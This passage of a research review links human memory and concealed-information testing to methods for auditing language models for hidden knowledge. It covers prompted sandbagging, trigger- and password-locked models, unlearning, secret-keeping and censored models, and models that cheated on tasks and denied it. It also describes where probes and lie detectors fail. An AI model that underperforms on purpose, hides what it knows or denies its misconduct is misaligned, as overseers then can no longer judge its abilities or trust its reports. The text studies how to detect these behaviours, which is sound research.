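The options in the pilot were always in the same order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because of their content. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), repeated the same 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and rotated by one to nine places. Llama should choose the same letter after the rotation if it was following letters, but its choice should move with the option's text if it was following content.

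The preregistered main test was inconclusive. When Llama was told to underperform and the answer options were reordered, it chose the same letter on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had required to conclude that it was choosing by letter. It chose the same text in its new position on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%.

The overall distribution of letters hardly changed, however. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, and the shares of F and G changed by less than a percentage point. Instructing Llama to underperform deliberately instead of answering normally shifted a net 48% of its answers to other letters, compared with only 2.5% for rotating the options.

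The 50% threshold was probably too high. If Llama had picked letters at random in these proportions, regardless of the question, it would have repeated the same letter about 31% of the time, not far below the observed 37.3%. But it would have followed the text only about 8% of the time, compared with the observed 19.7%, so content still had some influence.

That influence made Llama more likely to choose the right answer. After the rotation, it chose E on 72.1% of the questions where E was correct and on roughly 47% of the others. It also chose F and G much more often when they were correct. Llama was therefore not avoiding right answers, but its preference for certain letters hid most of its knowledge.

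#### Measuring the shift

Cacioli suggests using this shift to detect underperformance and measures it with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. In the follow-up, Llama's H fell from 0.972 when it answered normally to 0.681 when told to underperform. Calculating H requires only the model's answers, but it has to be compared with the model's H when it was trying, since many models favor some letters even then.

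So far the method has worked on one model with one instruction. Nobody knows how often it would raise a false alarm, for example when a model is confused by an unusual prompt. The size of the shift also varied for unknown reasons. With the same model and questions, the share of E was 31.8% in the pilot and 51.2% in the follow-up. Phi's preference for J, which had grown in the pilot when the model was told to underperform, did not reappear in the follow-up.

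### Would a larger model score below chance?

The pilot shows that small models can underperform without scoring below chance, so a test that looks only for below-chance scores can miss them. The pilot is much weaker evidence about larger models. Cacioli points out that larger models may follow instructions better and avoid right answers based on their content, in which case the clinical logic would apply. Cacioli cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when told to, while still doing well on other tests.

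The wording of the instruction may also have prevented below-chance scores. It told the models to perform like a much weaker model, which would score at chance or a little above. To score below chance, a model would have to find the right answer and then choose another, which is harder without written reasoning.

The experiments also did not test models that were trained to underperform or that do so for their own reasons. Such models might give quite different results, because they would not be responding to an explicit request in the prompt.

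#### Below chance without intent

A below-chance score from a larger model would not by itself show that it was failing on purpose. Qwen and Phi scored below chance because the prompt asked for unlikely answers. The Institute of Medicine treats a below-chance score in people as a sign of intent, but not necessarily of malingering, because the person's motive may be unknown.

A model can also score below chance without failing on purpose if the wrong options are especially tempting. In Cacioli's signal detection study, models in most conditions gave a higher probability to their own wrong answer than to the right one. A model doing its best would score below chance on a two-option test made of such pairs. The murder case avoided this problem because ten people who didn't know the answers had checked the questions first. For models, researchers could give the same questions to similar models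 that have no reason to underperform, and use their scores as the baseline instead of 10% or 50%.

Cacioli also reports on an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Detection methods based on accuracy alone failed. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) introduced another method, for researchers with access to a model's weights. They add random noise to the weights and test the model again. Noise should normally lower the score, but the score can rise if the noise disrupts the underperformance more than the underlying ability. Such a rise is evidence of hidden ability even if the original score was well above chance.

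## Can a guilty-knowledge test be run inside a model?

The guilty-knowledge test, which psychologists now usually call the Concealed Information Test, checks whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. It measures reactions that people can't easily control, such as sweating. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted the test to language models by reading their hidden states instead. The adapted test usually found the right answer when a model knew it but hid it. When the test finds nothing, it is much harder to say what the model knows.

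### A murder, a theft and a chess set

The psychologist David Lykken tried the test in 1959 on 49 male students. Some acted out a murder, some a theft, some both and some neither. The "murderers" knocked on an office door, lost a hand of poker to an assistant, pretended to kill him and hid the weapon in a desk drawer.

An experimenter who didn't know what each student had done then measured the student's skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The test had six multiple-choice questions about each crime, such as whether the unusual object in the murder room was a record, an easel, a candy box or a chess set. A student got two points on a question if the true detail drew the largest response, and one point if it drew the second largest. Lykken counted a student as guilty if they scored more than six points out of twelve.

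The test gave a guilty result in 44 of the 50 interrogations about a crime the student had committed, and an innocent result in all 48 about a crime the student had not committed. One student had earlier convinced the Soviet secret police that he knew nothing about the Hungarian underground, but Lykken's test gave a guilty result for both of his crimes. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, credits this experiment and a second one by Lykken with starting serious interest in the method.

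The test depends on innocent people being unable to tell which detail is true. If each question has five options, an innocent person will respond most strongly to the true detail about one time in five. Over ten such questions, this would happen five or more times for 3.3% of innocent people, and six or more times for 0.6%. An examiner can therefore reduce false accusations by asking more questions.

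*The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, 2003) combined 80 laboratory studies of skin responses. The average effect size was 1.55 standard deviations, which is the same kind of distance as d′, and the average AUC was 0.81. The effect was larger in studies with mock crimes, at 2.09. *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025) found a similar average effect for brain responses, 1.59, in 54 studies of the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something significant.

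The test has done worse with real suspects. In two studies of Israeli police cases, it wrongly implicated only 2% and 5% of innocent people but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The examiners had asked only roughly two questions per case. Real criminals may also fail to notice or remember some details, whereas most laboratory studies make sure participants learn them.

### Recognition without lying

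Lykken's students could not lie during the test, because they had been told not to answer. According to the usual explanation, people react involuntarily to anything with special significance for them, such as their own name. The true detail has that significance only for someone who recognises it. Lying may strengthen the reaction a little. In the studies that Ben-Shakhar and Elaad combined, the correlation between reaction and knowledge was 0.58 when people denied every item and 0.50 when they stayed silent.

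Ben-Shakhar points out that no known bodily response is specific to lying. An innocent person who hears "Did you do it?" may sweat as much as a guilty one. The Concealed Information Test avoids this problem, but a positive result shows only that the person knows the detail. In experiments, the test wrongly implicated 25–50% of innocent people who had learned the details of the crime.

People can react to something without being aware that they recognise it. *Knowledge without awareness* (1985) describes two people whom brain damage had left unable to recognise familiar faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. They still had frequent, large skin responses to the faces of people they had known, but not to those of strangers.

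### From skin to hidden states

In Dingeto's version, the model reads a multiple-choice question with all its options. The researcher records one layer's hidden state at the last token of each option, so each option has its own vector, just as each detail in Lykken's test had its own skin response.

The researcher first needs to know what recognition looks like in this model. This takes some questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the researcher subtracts the average vector of the distractors from the vector of the right option, then averages these differences over all the questions:

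w = average of (x_right − average x_distractor)

Armstrong and colleagues found their direction in much the same way. On a new question, the score of option j is the projection of its vector onto this direction:

r_j = x_j · w

Dingeto treats the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises. The divergence score compares it with the option the model actually gave:

D = highest r − r of the model's answer

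Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that on one known question the right option's vector is (3, 1) and the distractors average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). On another known question the difference is (2, 2). The average of these differences, w, is (2, 1), so an option's score is twice its first number plus its second. Someone then tells the model to give wrong answers, and it names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

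| Option | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (3, 2) | 8 |
| Sydney (the model's answer) | (1, 3) | 5 |
| Melbourne | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Perth | (0, 1) | 1 |

Canberra has the highest score, so D is 8 − 5 = 3. If the model had answered Canberra, D would be 0. If it did not know the capital, the four scores should be close together, and D would be small whichever city it named.

Calculating D doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question. Japanese police use the human test in a similar way when they don't know a detail, such as where a murder weapon is. They name several possible places and look for the largest response. Ben-Shakhar describes an experiment that used this approach with brain responses. It identified 10 of the 12 people who knew about a mock terrorist plot, but only 21 of the 36 details they knew. It accused no innocent people.

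Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no separate honest model and no collection of true and false statements. The term is a little generous, since someone still has to know which of the model's earlier answers were right to calculate w. Still, with only ten questions whose answers were known, the readout correctly identified gemma-2-9b's hidden answer 82% of the time. Another version used almost no labels and found the direction by looking for the main way the options' hidden states differed. It scored 81.2% on MMLU, compared with 82.5% for the labelled version.

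### Eight models told to answer wrongly

Dingeto told eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. Depending on the model, the readout found the right answer for 70–87% of the questions the model knew and 28–40% of those it did not know. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

A probe can score well on this kind of test without detecting any knowledge of the answer. If there are two options and the model always lies, the probe only has to detect which option the model is about to give and choose the other. One two-option probe scored 98.5% this way, but its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The readout described above passed the same test.

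The readout also worked on models trained to hide answers. Dingeto trained gemma-2-9b to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the readout still found 85% of the hidden answers. It found 93% in a model that other researchers had trained to answer well only when given a password, and 90% in one they had altered with circuit breaking, a method meant to disrupt a model's processing before it produces unwanted output.

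These high scores are less surprising if the models had to work out the right answer before they could avoid it. The readout might find fewer answers in a model that underperforms in some other way. When Dingeto trained gemma-2-9b to imitate a weaker model, the readout found only 63% of the hidden answers, although the uncertainty is large (52–74%). A useful next test would be to try the readout on a model like Cacioli's Llama, which underperformed mainly by favouring certain letters.

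#### Does the model use this direction?

To find out, Dingeto added a multiple of w to the hidden states at a wrong option's tokens. Gemma-2-9b then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% with random directions instead. It chose the option more often as the multiple increased. Phi-4 chose the steered option 12.2% of the time.

Adding the direction associated with writing the option's letter at the same tokens had no effect, so the recognition direction does more than push the model towards writing a particular letter. But steering with the recognition direction failed about four times out of five even in Gemma, and removing it did not show that it is necessary. The model probably uses other information as well.

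### Telling a hidden answer from an unknown one

An auditor who sees a wrong answer wants to know whether the model was hiding the right one or did not know it. Dingeto tested whether the direction D could separate these two cases. D came from a checkpoint saved before the training that changed the model's behaviour. Dingeto counted a question as known only if that checkpoint had answered it correctly in every rotation of the options.

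The table shows the AUC for telling hidden answers from unknown ones. The output-only method uses the model's behaviour, including its confidence in the answer it gave.

| Model | Readout | Text of options only | Output only | Readout and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | — |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

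The rows can't be compared with each other, because Dingeto used different questions and read more layers in the last two models. The readout was better than the output alone in two rows and about equal in the third. Combining the two worked best wherever Dingeto tried it.

In the model trained with a trigger, the direction found the hidden answer for 82% of questions, while the detector's AUC was 0.718. These figures aren't directly comparable, because finding the answer only requires ranking the options within one question, whereas the detector has to compare D across questions. K and a dataset-wide AUC differ in the same way in *Inside-Out*.

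The output-only method did well on the password-locked and circuit-broken models because they gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Dingeto therefore also compared gemma-2-9b's honest answers with lies it told with different degrees of confidence. As the lies became more confident, the output-only method's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the readout's stayed near 0.95. The readout should be most useful when a model lies confidently, though this experiment covers only one model and does not test whether the readout can tell confident lies from ignorance.

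#### Questions without options

The readout needs candidate answers, and an open question doesn't supply any. For questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Dingeto sampled answers from the model and used the distinct ones as candidates. Dingeto then gave the model each candidate after the question, and the readout scored the candidate's last token.

On questions for which an honest model had produced both a right and a wrong answer, the readout picked the right candidate 71% of the time. Chance was 42%, and choosing the model's most frequent answer scored 56%. On a model trained to hide answers, the readout scored 74%, but a method that used only the text scored 68%, so most of the readout's success may have come from picking the candidate that looked most relevant to the question.

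D did not work well here because one candidate nearly always scored higher than the others. Dingeto instead used the highest score itself, which distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.776.

This version has a practical weakness because some candidates came from the model while a prompt or trigger was making it answer properly. An auditor who already has the trigger can just ask the model, and one who doesn't may never get the right answer among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a probe to choose among sampled answers.

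### Does the signal disappear with the knowledge?

Dingeto's most ambitious claim is that the readout can distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Dingeto defines knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none of these works. This definition does not depend on the readout, so researchers can check whether the two agree.

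Dingeto used two unlearning methods for the erased cases. RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, trains a model to change its hidden states when it processes the topic it is supposed to forget. NPO, or Negative Preference Optimization, treats the answers to be forgotten like rejected responses in preference training. The test questions came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

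| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Questions the model did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, RMU | 85% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU | 85% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 85% | 38% | 35% |

The readout fell almost to its level for unknown questions in all three cases. On the older model Zephyr-7B, it fell from 91% to 46% with RMU and to 51% with NPO, which Dingeto describes as a partial drop. The models that were hiding answers behaved quite differently, so the readout separated the two groups in these experiments.

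But RMU directly changes the hidden states that the readout measures, so it could make the readout fail while leaving much of the information in the weights. NPO is better evidence because it trains the model's answers instead, and it had nearly the same effect as RMU on Qwen. Even so, an NPO model might have stopped computing the right answers to these questions while still having some of what it needs to compute them.

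The readout also fell for topics that were not being unlearned. When Dingeto used RMU on cybersecurity alone, the readout fell to 34% for that topic, but it also fell from 91% to 68% for biology and from 76% to 51% for chemistry. Dingeto calls the specificity "clean", which seems too strong for drops of 23 and 25 points on topics the model was supposed to keep. The unlearned Qwen and Zephyr models, which came from other researchers, also lost too much knowledge.

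### Relearning and savings

A memory that fails every recall and recognition test may still make relearning faster. Hermann Ebbinghaus, one of the first psychologists to study memory experimentally, measured this in the 1880s. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. The reduction in effort is called savings:

savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) / effort the first time

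If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 40%. Someone who had kept nothing from the first session should need about 20 minutes again, apart from any general improvement with practice.

Something similar happens in prosopagnosia. According to Bobes and colleagues (2004), people who can't recognise familiar faces can still learn to match names to those faces more easily than to unfamiliar ones. Some information about the familiar faces has survived, and new learning can build on it.

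Language models also seem to relearn facts quickly after unlearning. Dingeto cites several studies, including work by Deeb and Roger and by Hu and colleagues, in which light fine-tuning or small changes to the weights recovered much of the lost ability. Other researchers have taken such results to mean that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it. Dingeto does not dispute that models can relearn, and calls the knowledge erased only in the sense that no prompt brings it out.

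Researchers need a control before they can count fast relearning as savings. If the new training text contains the tested answers, a capable model might learn them quickly even if it had never seen them. Researchers could give the same training to a similar model that never learned the facts, and compare how much training each model needs. They could also retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on unrelated ones that the new text doesn't mention. If the model recalls those too, the information must still have been in the weights.

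In Tulving's terms, a readout with no sign of a fact is evidence that the fact is no longer accessible from the question, but it does not show that the fact is no longer available. Dingeto writes that a readout at the level of unknown questions "is evidence that the knowledge is gone and not held back at the output". It is reasonable to conclude that the models tested are not holding the knowledge back at the output, but the relearning studies are a good reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone.

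How much this matters depends on who can change the weights. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and doesn't let users fine-tune it, ensuring that no prompt can elicit dangerous knowledge could be enough. But if anyone can download the model, they can retrain it, so a readout that detects no dangerous knowledge offers little reassurance.

### Other reasons for silence

The readout also gives no signal when a model never had the knowledge, and Dingeto acknowledges that the readout can't be used to distinguish this case from erasure. An auditor needs the earlier checkpoint to show that the model once knew the answer.

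The test may also miss what a model knows because the researcher reads the wrong layer or doesn't rescale the hidden states. In gemma-2-9b, the readout found 85% of the hidden answers at layer 24 of 43, but in the earliest and latest layers it did little better than it did on unknown questions. On Gemma 3 it scored only 38.9% at first, because a few very large numbers in the hidden states outweighed the rest. After Dingeto put all the numbers on a common scale, it scored 73.5%.

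Dingeto ran a positive control alongside the RMU test to check that the readout still worked. The control scored 75.1%, while recognition of the unlearned answers was no better than for unknown questions. This makes a general failure of the readout unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the unlearned facts had moved to a form that this direction misses.

The absence of a skin response can be misleading in people too. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* describes four people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. A Concealed Information Test based on sweating would have missed this knowledge, even though they could report it.

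Training can also teach a model to evade the readout while keeping its knowledge, so Dingeto recommends the readout only for models that have not had such training, and alongside other checks.

The evidence so far comes from small models, mostly with single training runs, and the method requires access to hidden states, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. The detector also needs the earlier checkpoint, which a developer checking its own unlearning should have. That developer could add a savings test by lightly retraining the model on half of the forgotten questions and reading its hidden states on the other half. If recognition returned on that half too, the model would have retained the knowledge but been unable to retrieve it before the retraining.

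## Do cues work on models trained to keep something back?

Most models trained to keep a secret reveal it when a researcher writes the first few words of their answer for them. These words resemble a retrieval cue but contain no information about the secret. They probably work by bypassing the training to withhold it, so they can show that a model has the knowledge even if it never had trouble retrieving it.

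### Three planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secrets in three kinds of model so that the researchers would know what each one was hiding. The first kind answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The second follows instructions written in Base64, a simple code for text, but does not reveal them. The third gives hints about a word, such as *gold*, without saying it.

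The training data for the gender and secret-word models never stated the secret. The models had to infer it, for example from health advice meant for women. Further examples taught them to refuse when someone asked directly.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned the information they were trained to hide. They gave the gender models 400 two-option questions whose answers depended on the user's gender, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The models scored about as well as the original model when it was told the user's gender. The original model scored near chance when it wasn't told. The two-option test therefore revealed knowledge that the models denied having when asked directly.

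Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-option score, by contrast, fell to chance when the model was withholding answers. The difference is probably that the gender models had learned to refuse direct questions about gender but to use what they knew everywhere else. A forced choice can reveal withheld knowledge only if the model doesn't also withhold it when choosing.

Some of the right answers may have been learned responses to familiar questions. One published test question, about daily iron intake, closely resembles a training example. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the models on new tasks, such as translating sentences whose grammar depends on the user's gender. The female version still assumed that the user was male 23% of the time. The paper also examined seven families of models with planted secrets or hidden behaviours, and found little evidence that most of them held the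 beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

### Which methods revealed the secrets?

Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller language model as an auditor to guess each secret. They gave the auditor the secret-keeper's reply to a direct question and the output of one other method. The table shows how often the auditor correctly guessed the gender or the word. For the coded instruction, it shows how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

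| What the auditor saw besides the reply | User's gender | Coded instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 13 | 1% |
| An answer that the researchers had started | 95% | 96 | 4% |
| A user's message written by the model | 98% | 97 | 7% |
| The most useful reading of hidden states | 87% | 52 | 4% |
| A reply after many examples of secrets being revealed | 56% | 18 | 2% |
| A reply with noise added to the hidden states | 57% | 17 | 1% |

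Two methods revealed the gender and the instruction almost every time. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

Half of the models had learned that the user was female and half that the user was male, so the gender result includes a check on false alarms. If starting the answer had only made the models more willing to name a gender, the auditor would have been right about half the time.

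Reading the hidden states worked less well. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its hidden states may then contain no trace of it. Dingeto's readout partly avoids this problem by showing the model the possible answers.

When the auditor instead saw replies to ordinary requests for hints, it guessed the secret word 42% of the time. Adding the best readings of hidden states raised this to about 85%. Adding the same readings from the original model made its guesses worse, so the useful information came from the training.

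The first two methods succeeded except on the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the methods worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. The model could evidently retrieve the concept but had learned not to produce the English word for it. A first-letter hint might fail here for the same reason.

### Questions that Chinese models censor

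Some models withhold information that no experimenter planted in them. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored articles. For 72 of them, the model's written reasoning included keywords from the topic but its answer included none. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. Because the keywords came from the questions, the result shows that the model avoided these topics, but not that it knew particular facts about them.

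In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested for the facts themselves. They wrote 960 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. The final test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 reference facts, which GPT-4.1 mini supplied and another model checked.

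A third model gave each response an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The table shows the average score for two Qwen models.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 43 | 17 |
| Truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation | 66 | 26 |
| Continuing a document instead of replying in a chat | 63 | 35 |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 60 | 26 |
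| Removing a direction linked to refusal | 55 | 26 |
| Starting the model's answer | 53 | 23 |
| An instruction to be honest | 52 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning on honesty in general | 52 | 40 |
| Having the model write the user's message | 38 | 16 |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94, so no method came close to removing the censorship. Having the model write the user's message worked almost perfectly on two of the planted secrets but made the censored models slightly worse. Qwen3-32B usually went on to write a reply too, which was still censored.

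The two most effective methods for Qwen3-32B also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 83 when it continued a document and to 77 after truthful examples. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27 to 76 with the first method and to 51 with the second.

Asking repeatedly also helped. A single response from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts on average. Over ten responses to each question, the model mentioned 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. Truthful examples raised this share to 86%. The smaller model gained most from fine-tuning on honesty, which raised its share over ten responses from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data did not cover the censored topics, which is strong evidence that the model already knew the missing facts.

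### Does the method cue the memory or remove the reluctance?

A retrieval cue, such as a category heading or a first letter, gives information about the missing item. A method that removes reluctance doesn't need to. The openings that Cywiński and colleagues used mentioned a secret but gave no information about it, so they couldn't have narrowed a search. The models also used their secrets in ordinary answers, which suggests that they could already retrieve them.

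For the censored models, too, much of the improvement seems to come from weakening the effect of their training to withhold information. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B became notably more honest when the conversation was filled with replies to random chat questions, unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped. Neither method could have reminded a model of censored facts, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. But honesty fell when the fine-tuning used DeepSeek's replies to the same chat questions, so the effect of fine-tuning also depends on whose answers the model learns from.

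Continuing a document is harder to classify. The model learned to censor itself in chats, so removing the chat format may weaken the censorship. But it learned most of its facts from documents in pretraining, so the document format may also restore part of the context in which it learned them, which would make the format a retrieval cue in Tulving's sense. The method also produced longer responses, which had more room for facts.

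An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing facts that a model withholds to equally obscure facts that it fails to recall but was not trained to hide. Researchers would ask for each fact with an opening that contains no information about it, with the first letter of the answer, and with no help, drawing new samples each time. If the opening helped only with the withheld facts, it would be removing reluctance. If it also helped with the others, it would be aiding retrieval or giving the model more tokens to compute over, as the meaningless filler did in *Thinking to Recall*. A first letter should help mainly with the facts that are hard to retrieve.

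The first letters would also need a control. Cooney and colleagues warn that an opening containing part of an answer may change what the model believes instead of revealing it. Giving the model wrong first letters would show how often it accepts whatever the opening suggests.

### Do these methods change the criterion or the sensitivity?

If a model withholds because its threshold for answering is too high, lowering the threshold should produce more true statements and more false ones. This happened when Casademunt and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen3-VL-8B. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, the share of facts mentioned rose from 14.1% to 24.5%, and the share of responses that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

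Truthful examples had a different effect on Qwen3-32B. They raised the share of facts mentioned from 45% to 72% and lowered the share of responses with a contradiction from 37% to 21%. Refusals hardly changed. A lower threshold for answering can't explain these results, which look at first like an increase in sensitivity.

It could also be a change in a different criterion, which is how much evidence the model needs before it departs from the official account. A bias towards that account makes a model omit facts and contradict them, so removing the bias would improve both figures even if the model became no better at telling true claims from false ones.

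To check this, researchers would need to include false accusations against the Chinese government. A model that had only lost its bias would accept more of them, while one with better sensitivity would not. The reference facts in this study were all true. An invented accusation would have counted as a contradiction only if it conflicted with one of them, though one that didn't might still have lowered the honesty score.

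#### Judging their own false answers

The censored models could often recognise their own false answers without any special training. Casademunt and colleagues asked each model to judge the accuracy of its earlier responses, either presented as another model's or in a follow-up question about its own last reply. The table shows how often each model flagged false responses (hits) and truthful ones (false alarms), with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

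| Judge and setting | False responses flagged | Truthful responses flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as another model's response | 81% | 8% | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, as its own | 78% | 27% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as another model's response | 96% | 29% | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, as its own | 21% | 52% | −0.9 | +0.4 |

When the two Qwen models judged the responses as another model's, they had almost the same sensitivity, but the smaller one flagged responses more readily. GPT-4.1 mini reached a d′ of 2.8 on Qwen3-32B's responses, not much better than Qwen3-32B's own 2.3. This suggests that much of the knowledge needed to tell true responses from false ones was available while the models were still censored, and that the elicitation methods mainly changed what the models would say.

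The follow-up question reduced sensitivity and moved the criterion. Qwen3-VL-8B admitted errors in its truthful responses more often than in its false ones. Like a below-chance score on a forced choice, this doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive.

These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, which made the task easier, and the margin of error for the smaller model's truthful responses was about nine points. The follow-up question covered bias as well as accuracy, so a model might recognise propaganda by its tone without knowing the facts the propaganda leaves out.

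### Can a reader tell that a model is hiding something?

An auditor may not know which topic a model is hiding, and so can't ask or hint about it. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) looked for traces of concealment in stories that models wrote about unrelated subjects. They instructed or fine-tuned models to hide what they knew about one of five topics, such as athletes or wars. They then trained a small classifier to tell these models' stories from those of unmodified models.

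The classifier was over 95% accurate on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to hide a topic, even if it had not seen that model or topic before. It was much less accurate when models were instructed to hide the topic. It could not detect concealment by instruction at all in Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when it had trained on stories from the same model. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by instruction was harder to detect in larger models, but concealment by fine-tuning was easy to detect at every size.

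The classifier may have been detecting damage from the fine-tuning instead of concealment, since the fine-tuned models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. Testing it on a control model fine-tuned in the same way for a harmless purpose would show whether it flags that model too. The failure on large models is also weaker evidence than the paper's subtitle, *Larger Language Models Are Better Knowledge Concealers*, implies. Ashok and colleagues report that the classifier gave every story the same label, so it had learned nothing useful, and another method might still find a trace. A model may also not be concealing anything about athletes while it writes about dragons.

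Larger models were worse at hiding a secret when the reader knew what to look for. Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. Another copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Llama 4 was right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%, although no story contained its secret word. One story written with the secret *lighthouse* was about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters left no detectable trace of the secret, but readers matched the 70-billion-parameter model's stories to the right word 84% of the time.

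A stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the word pushed six of the seven models tested below chance. GPT-5.4 picked the right story only 8.8% of the time, because stories that avoided a word seemed less related to it than the alternatives did. Always reversing its choice would have given the right answer 91% of the time. But when readers had no options to choose from, they named the word in only 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 under the weaker instruction.

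### Auditing stronger models

Asking directly doesn't work well on the strongest models either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Training can also make a model much less likely to confess. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, built to test auditing methods. In one group, training the models to deny their behaviour cut their confession rate from 51% to 2%.

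Starting a model's answer for it may not be enough to reveal what it was trained to keep back. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters could tell them apart, but starting the answer could not, nor could having the model speak as someone other than the assistant. If the behaviour appears sooner in a model that already had it, this resembles Ebbinghaus's test of savings in relearning. These were open models with known behaviours, so the result may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

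An auditor also has to allow for false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns its auditor that a model with no hidden goal will invent one if told it has one. These invented goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next, so the auditor compares several answers from the same model.

Lie detectors have a similar problem with thresholds. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to keep a secret that the models mentioned in their written reasoning but denied in their answers. The three detectors that relied on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly,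 fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

Part of this drop came from the threshold. One probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUC was still 0.75. The researchers had set its threshold using ordinary chat replies, and it was wrong for these models. To correct it, an auditor would need examples of the model lying and telling the truth about its secret, and nobody has those when the secret is unknown.

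The fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that the test favoured this detector, because they kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. The detector may also become less useful with newer models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

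## Where does the comparison with human memory break down?

In a laboratory recognition test, people judge whether they encountered an item on a particular occasion. Researchers who test language models usually ask whether a fact is true. This is closer to a quiz than to the list-learning experiments that the terms "recognition" and "recall" come from. Tests of models and people also differ in how often researchers can repeat them, what effort means and what a hint does. Each of these differences weakens a different conclusion.

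### Remembering an occasion and knowing a fact

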